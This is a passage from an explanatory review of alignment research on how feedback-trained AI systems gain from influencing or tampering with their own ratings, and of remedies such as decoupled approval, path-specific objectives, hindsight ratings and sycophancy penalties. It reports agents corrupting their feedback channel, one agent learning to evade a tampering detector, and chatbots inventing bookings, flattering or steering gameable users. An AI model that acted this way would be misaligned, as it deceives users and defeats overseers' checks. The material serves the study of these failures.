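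In the rocks and diamonds example, Everitt and colleagues use a default policy that goes to the user and stays there. The agent only has to predict what feedback people would have given under that policy, so unlike direct learning, this design doesn't need a rule that connects feedback to what people really want. The agent can learn to make this prediction if the causes of feedback work the same way in the real and hypothetical worlds.

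The agent may also ignore a correction that people would not have made under the default policy. Suppose the honest review teaches the woman about delivery costs, and she then asks for stricter reviews. A chatbot trained on counterfactual feedback might keep to the standards she would have had without that review, because the design discards good changes along with bad ones. The design can still do harm, since it would push Derek into poetry, as the natural-shifts objective would.

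Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent plan as if its learning process will not change. It would then have no reason to stop users from replacing a process that caused trouble.

### Responding to preferences without using them

A chatbot should respond when a user's preferences change, but it shouldn't be rewarded for changing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a way to separate the two. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs.

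Let *Z* be the delicate part of the world and *S* the rest. An ordinary agent counts every effect of an action *a* on its total reward *U*, including effects that pass through *Z*. A path-specific agent instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where *Z* with the subscript *ā* is the course that the delicate part would have taken under some default action *ā*. This removes the path from the action through *Z* to reward. The agent still observes the real *Z* and can adapt to it.

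Designers can estimate that course by simulating a default policy, by using a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or by holding the state at its present value. Counterfactual feedback uses the first approach and optimising the current reward function uses the last, so Farquhar and colleagues treat both as special cases of their method. Their method also covers delicate states that directly affect the rest of the world, as a person's standards do.

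In the simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. A short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push that person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay put, so it expects no points from the short path and takes the long one.

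In another version, the agent acts at random one time in ten and sometimes pushes the person in by accident. When that happens, it takes the short path because the way is already clear. The method gives the agent no reason either to push the person in or to help them out.

The team also reused the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' study of selection between competing learners. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty, since winning loyalty with good recommendations seemed acceptable. When the outer loop compared recommenders, it scored each one as if its recommendations had not changed users' interests. All three ways of estimating the default course slowed the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy and no noticeable effect on loyalty.

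Interests still drifted, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing the same topics repeatedly. So removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. People may not be stable. The articles a user finds most interesting might also radicalise them, and praise chosen only because the woman enjoys it could still make her less careful.

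The path-specific effect is also hard to estimate outside a simulation, because it combines the consequences of two different actions. An experimenter can't show the woman one reply and have her standards develop as they would have after a different one. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally can't identify such effects over more than one step.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

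Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, don't need to predict a hypothetical world. Their agent learns from a supervisor's approval of single actions, and the supervisor is supposed to take long-term consequences into account, as in MONA. Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, one to carry out and one to ask about.
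2. It carries out the first action, which may corrupt the feedback channel.
3. The supervisor rates the action the agent asked about, and the agent receives this rating with any corruption added.
4. Training adjusts the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose one action does the task and deserves a rating of 1, while another deserves 0 but adds 10 points to whatever rating the agent receives. If the agent always asks about the action it has just taken, it receives 1 for the task and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it instead draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, and its policy chooses each option half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 points to both ratings. They become 6 for the task and 5 for tampering, so doing the task still has the higher rating.

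In symbols, let *k* be the action the agent asks about, δ(*s*, *k*) its true approval and *c* the corruption. Policy-gradient training changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The corruption separates out because it depends on the action taken and not on the action *k*. The last factor is zero because the policy's probabilities add up to 1 whatever its parameters are. On average, training therefore proceeds as if there were no corruption.

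With Q-learning, drawing the two actions independently isn't quite enough. While the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers and asks about tampering more often, so over the whole of training, questions about tampering tend to coincide with inflated ratings. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions the agent rarely asks about. In a two-action example like this one, the corrected method favoured the right action at least four-fifths of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected method did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval-based Q-learning did so in none.

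They then trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by pushing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
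| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the blocks cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. Most of the improvement came from myopic approval, which gives an agent no reason to seek out the blocks. Agents trained this way still tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients it brought tampering down to the accidental rate.

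The detector was a neural network trained to recognise tampering. When it detected tampering, the agent's reward fell and the episode could end. It caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that had trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time.

Decoupled approval has a clear advantage here because the supervisor never had to recognise tampering. But the supervisor was a network trained on the true reward, so its approval was far more accurate than a person's would be. Each method's results are averages over only two training runs.

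### What a chatbot would need

To apply decoupled approval to a chatbot, a company could send a user one reply and ask her to rate another that the model drew separately. If the first reply put her in a good mood, all her ratings would rise about equally and the effect would cancel out. The lesson about timid founders would not cancel out, because it would make her rate encouragement higher and careful reviews lower. Uesato and colleagues call actions that specifically raise their own ratings "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that such actions break the method's assumption. They suspect the method could still work if these actions were rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

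Decoupling is also harder with language. A person can judge whether to push a block without the block being moved, but they have to read a persuasive reply to rate it. Decoupling can therefore reduce the influence of earlier replies on a rating, but not the influence of the reply being judged. Standard RLHF with paid annotators already provides much of this benefit, so decoupling would matter more for a product that trains on its own users' ratings.

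Counterfactual feedback and most path-specific objectives need a harmless default for comparison, and it isn't obvious what that should be for a chatbot. If the default is silence, a user might ask a friend or another company's chatbot instead. If it is an earlier version of the same model, that version may already flatter people. A company could keep a randomly chosen group of users on a plain, fixed model and use their ratings to estimate what everyone's standards would have been. This would measure average differences between groups, but not how a particular person would have judged a particular reply.

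These designs also need a causal model that separates a reply's effect on a user from its effect on her standards. Ratings alone are a poor basis for such a model, even before a chatbot has influenced anyone. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users' aims affect both the questions they ask and the replies they prefer. A reward model can therefore fail to separate the users' aims from their questions, and mispredict what the same people would prefer if they asked something else.

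*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method meant to keep irrelevant features of a reply, such as its length, from affecting a language model's reward. Ideally, the training data would include pairs of replies that differ only in such a feature, but it is very hard to cut a reply from length 100 to length 50 without changing anything else. The method therefore relies on statistical patterns that its causal diagram implies. Both papers apply causal reasoning to language-model rewards, but they address misleading patterns in existing data, not a model's influence on the people who supply the data. No test of decoupled approval or path-specific objectives on a language model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

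Training on feedback the model cannot influence would be easiest to try with simulated users, because researchers can copy them. Researchers could use a setting like the one in which Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave advice on risky actions. One copy of a user could talk to the model being trained, while another received only a fixed, cautious reply. The second copy could then rate the model's later replies, and the researchers could check whether the model still learned to leave out the dangers. This test would use the simulator as its causal model of the user, so how well the result applied to real people would depend on how closely changes in the simulated users' standards matched changes in real users' standards.

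## Can better feedback or a corrected reward remove the gain from influence?

Preventing a chatbot from influencing its feedback takes a causal model of the user, which developers don't have. It is easier to keep training on approval and change when people give it, who gives it, or how it turns into a reward. Some of these changes reduce the gain from influencing people. Others leave the gain in place but penalise recognised signs of influence, such as agreement with a false claim.

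### Rating advice after seeing its results

People who rate advice as soon as they get it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can affect the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the outcome first. Let *z* be a person's state of mind after a conversation, θ their preferences, and *EU*(*s*, *z*; θ) the utility they can expect if the world is in state *s*. The two kinds of rating then estimate

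$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z;\theta)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[EU(s,z;\theta)\big]$$

Here *b* is what the person believes about the world, and *P* is an AI model's estimate of the world, made without reading the conversation. If a chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, *b* changes and the foresight value rises, but *P* stays the same. The second formula still depends on the person's state of mind *z* because *z* affects what they do next, such as whether they buy the television.

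Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products and buys one or none. A larger language model then reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement. The customer compares two such experiences, and the researchers train the chatbot on which one the customer prefers.

The team used three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each option had a price and eight features, which only the chatbot could see in full. A customer who bought nothing got a true utility of 0, and one who bought something without the required feature got −1. Otherwise, the utility was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid.

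In the shopping task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. When the model was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the Llama model simulated the outcomes itself.

The team then tested two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot on 200 people, who shopped for a product with an assigned feature. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase had the feature, rated the chatbot again, and decided whether to return the product.

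| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that compared the two chatbots on immediate satisfaction would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. However, the task suited the method, because a single fact largely settled whether the advice was good and the participants learned it within minutes. A business plan, by contrast, can fail for many reasons besides the advice.

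Training with a simulator can still favour steering people towards choices that the simulator overrates. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors do little harm because the chatbot's reply can't change them, but the reply does change what the customer buys. If the simulator ignored delivery costs, for example, it would show the woman with the meal kits making a profit, and the polished praise would keep its high score.

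### Hindsight after a person has changed

The theory behind hindsight ratings holds a person's preferences fixed. Suppose raters see *N* steps of what follows a conversation, and each step's reward lies between *r*_min and *r*_max. Liang and colleagues prove that the steps they don't see can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

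where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, ten steps of hindsight leave up to 3.1 points unseen, and 50 steps leave less than 0.05. A rater who sees enough will therefore judge almost as if they had seen everything, but by whatever standards they hold at the time.

Hindsight removes the gain from misleading people about results they later see, but not the gain from changing how they judge those results. If the woman's standards are unchanged, a $3,000 loss will lower her rating of the polished praise. But if she has absorbed the lesson about timid founders, she may see the same loss as something bold founders must accept, and still approve. Hindsight then works like the final-reward objective, which favors converting Bob because the converted Bob judges the outcome.

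A developer could instead show the results to a simulated copy of the woman from before the conversation. That would remove the gain from changing her, but it would bring back the drawbacks of judging by initial preferences. Ambitious Derek, for example, might look at his future as an unhappy poet and still approve. The customers in Liang and colleagues' experiments kept the same requirement throughout, so the experiments test neither case.

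### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues correct the reward instead of the ratings. They consider only policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did, and look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF produces. The divergence here has two parts. One depends on how much the total share of agreeing replies changes, and the other on how much the relative probabilities of replies change within the agreeing group and within the correcting group. The second part is zero if the policy scales the probabilities of all agreeing replies down by one factor and those of all correcting replies up by another.

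Since training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(*sr*), this scaling is the same as subtracting a constant λ from the reward of every agreeing reply. With *p*, *m*₁ and *m*₀ defined as before, the odds of agreement after training become

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{-s\lambda}\,\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

These equal the starting odds when e^(*s*λ) = *m*₁/*m*₀. No penalty is necessary if training would reduce agreement anyway, so

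$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the muscle example, *s* = 2, *m*₁ = e and *m*₀ = 1, which gives a penalty of λ = 0.5. Each agreeing reply then gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as a correction, so the odds of agreement stay at 3:7 and agreement falls back from 54% to 30%. The same penalty works at any optimisation strength here because every agreeing reply has the same reward. In the variant where a tenth of the agreeing replies are fawning, the required penalty is zero for very weak optimisation and about 0.35 at strength 2.

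The correction only prevents agreement from increasing. Reducing agreement with the muscle myth to 10% at strength 2 would require a penalty of about 1.17. Each request has its own ideal penalty, which would take a lot of computation to find and might not apply to new requests. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty that keeps average agreement constant, although agreement could still rise on some requests and fall on others.

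Applying the penalty requires knowing when the user is wrong and when a reply agrees with them. If the penalty applied to all agreement, training would also punish a chatbot for confirming true beliefs. Agreement is difficult to detect because a reply can endorse a claim through its framing or what it leaves out. Suppose the detector misses one in five of the starting model's agreeing replies in the muscle example, and the penalty stays at 0.5.

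| Optimisation strength | Agreement without a penalty | Agreement with the penalty | Share of agreeing replies that the detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 54% | 37% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 75% |

A penalty on detected agreement would cancel the gain from agreeing if the detector were perfect, but a real detector picks up only the known signs. Replies it misses keep their full reward, so stronger training shifts agreement into forms it can't detect.

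### Penalties in practice

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, using about 400 examples. Opinion questions alone would have taught the probe to flag all agreement, so they added film reviews that a user had described correctly or incorrectly, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. Papadatos and Freedman then subtracted a multiple of its score from the reward.

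To test the corrected reward, the researchers had a chatbot comment on 300 poems. The user gave no opinion, said they liked the poem, or said they disliked it, and GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The researchers sampled up to 32 comments each time and kept the one with the highest reward. Larger samples made the chosen comments follow the user's opinion more closely under the original reward and less closely under the corrected one.

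This shows that the penalty can work, but the conditions were fairly easy. Some of the probe's training examples were, like the test cases, comments on poems that a user liked or disliked. Picking from 32 comments puts much less pressure on a detector than training a model against it does. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, agents learned to evade a tampering detector only after they had trained against it.

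*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trained models on a reward with separate terms, including one aimed at pressure from authority. On an existing sycophancy test, five models became 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to follow an answer the user had suggested, but only 0 to 4 points less likely to give in when challenged. The training brought no improvement when users were emotionally invested in an opinion. The paper attributes this to the reward term targeting authority rather than emotional pressure.

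Zhang and colleagues had less success when they penalised endorsement in their empathetic chatbot. In three runs of one version, the penalty eliminated endorsement once, reduced it once and failed once. They tested only their own penalties, not the one Shapira and colleagues derived, and they do not recommend their penalties as a fix.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies on the chatbots that had learned to exploit gameable users. First, they mixed examples from two publicly available safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot remained almost as harmful. But its scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

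For the second remedy, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before training. The team tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a list of written principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto above 2;
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations used as thumbs-down examples instead of thrown away.

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. With filtering, the chatbot in the booking setting stopped inventing successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. This steering is harder to notice than an invented booking, which users would probably have discovered eventually.

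The judge recognised most of the harm in therapy and politics, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour there from borderline conversations that the judge had let through. This would be expected if users' ratings still decide which of the remaining conversations count as good. The filter removes the harm that a judge can recognise, and training then favours whichever remaining conversations please gameable users. Adding safety data doesn't change the reward for pleasing these users either.

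### Replacing the user as judge

A developer can weaken the incentive more directly by using a different judge for the replies. In Constitutional AI, which Lambert describes, people write a set of principles for an AI model to apply. The model first criticises and revises its own answers, and is then trained to imitate the revised versions. Next, a model uses the principles to choose between pairs of replies, and RLHF proceeds as usual with those choices.

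If the judge and the principles stay fixed, changing a user's standards no longer raises the reward directly, but exploiting the judge's errors still does. The judge may also pick up the user's wishes from the conversation, as the judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may have done.

Written principles can also reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the instructions for supportiveness, responses scored higher for validating the user's views and lower for challenging them. The instructions for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. A model trained for supportiveness wrongly agreed with users 6 percentage points more often than one trained for its opposite, about twice the average gap for the 20 values.

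Better instructions did not help much in that experiment. With a neutral judge, the model agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of cases, and instructions that rewarded the opposites of the 20 values lowered the average by only one point. The model was small and the training was short, so a longer run might show a larger effect.

Papadatos and Freedman found more encouraging signs in Starling-RM, a reward model fitted only to AI judgements. Selecting the comments on poems that Starling-RM scored highest reduced sycophancy, even without the probe. Selecting with UltraRM, which is partly fitted to human judgements, increased it. But UltraRM is also larger, and a chatbot trained against Starling-RM was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from. The comparison therefore can't show that replacing human judgements with AI judgements removes the bias.

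Independent human raters have a similar advantage over users, because a model usually can't tailor its replies to them. Williams and colleagues note that this advantage is weaker when annotators rate their own conversations with the model, as they did for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit gives a further reason to prefer independent raters on serious matters. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors mostly judge answers to their own questions, the margin in favour of the more validating reply grew from 7.8 points when stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. In HH-RLHF, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9, and in Community Alignment it stayed below 2. This fits the idea that people want agreement most about their own important decisions. But the datasets differ in too many other ways to establish this, and HH-RLHF's raters also judged their own conversations.

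Using independent raters removes the direct gain from changing a user, and it should reduce the gain from telling users what they already believe. It doesn't remove the gain from exploiting errors that most raters make. If the raters also overlook the delivery cost, they will still prefer the polished praise.

### Changing the mix of users

A company that wants to keep training on its users' reactions could check how many of them reward validation, or add users who reward being challenged, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. With the invented values used earlier, endorsing everyone produces an average gain when validation-seekers make up more than 20% of users. They make up 24.6% of RLVER's mix. Adding 23 users who don't seek validation for every 100 already in the mix would bring the share down to 20% and the average gain to zero.

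Zhang and colleagues did not test adding such users. In their runs without validation-seekers, endorsement stayed level instead of falling, so changing the mix of users might stop endorsement from rising without reversing an earlier rise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly recommend rebalancing preference data so that validating responses are not preferred mainly where users need correction, but did not train a model on rebalanced data.

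A better mix of users can remove the average gain from endorsing everyone, but only while the model can't distinguish users whose feedback is gameable from the rest. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot targeted gameable users even when they were only 2% of the total.

### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training doesn't use ratings. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) observe that a model often answers correctly until the user mentions a view. They record the model's answer to the plain question, then train it to give the same answer when the user suggests a wrong one. In a second version, they train the model's internal activity to match instead of its words.

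Both versions of the training reduced sycophancy on multiple-choice questions in models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on the plain questions. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, resisted the user's suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after training on internal activity. With its activity directly replaced by that from the plain question, it resisted 86% of the time, so training achieved only part of the possible benefit.

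Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the method so that the model learns from its own current answers. The model answers a question *x̃* that includes the user's wrong suggestion. A frozen copy of the starting model sees only the plain question *x* and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token *y_t* of that answer. Training then reduces the average of

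$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where π_θ is the model and π_T the frozen copy. Averaged over three models, the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for training on recorded answers. Training on recorded answers also cost one model 15 to 35 points on tests of general ability, while the new method cost it about 7 at most.

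These are good results for a known cue, but the test questions had the same format as the training questions. A developer also has to know which part of a prompt the model should ignore, and some details should change the answer. User profiles raised one model's inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, but a chatbot trained to ignore profiles might also ignore a user's nut allergy.

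The method also assumes that the model behaves well on the plain question. A chatbot that praises the meal-kit plan even without encouragement from the woman would learn to praise it consistently. Consistency training doesn't change the reward either, so if the developer later trains the chatbot on users' ratings again, agreement will bring as high a reward as it did before.
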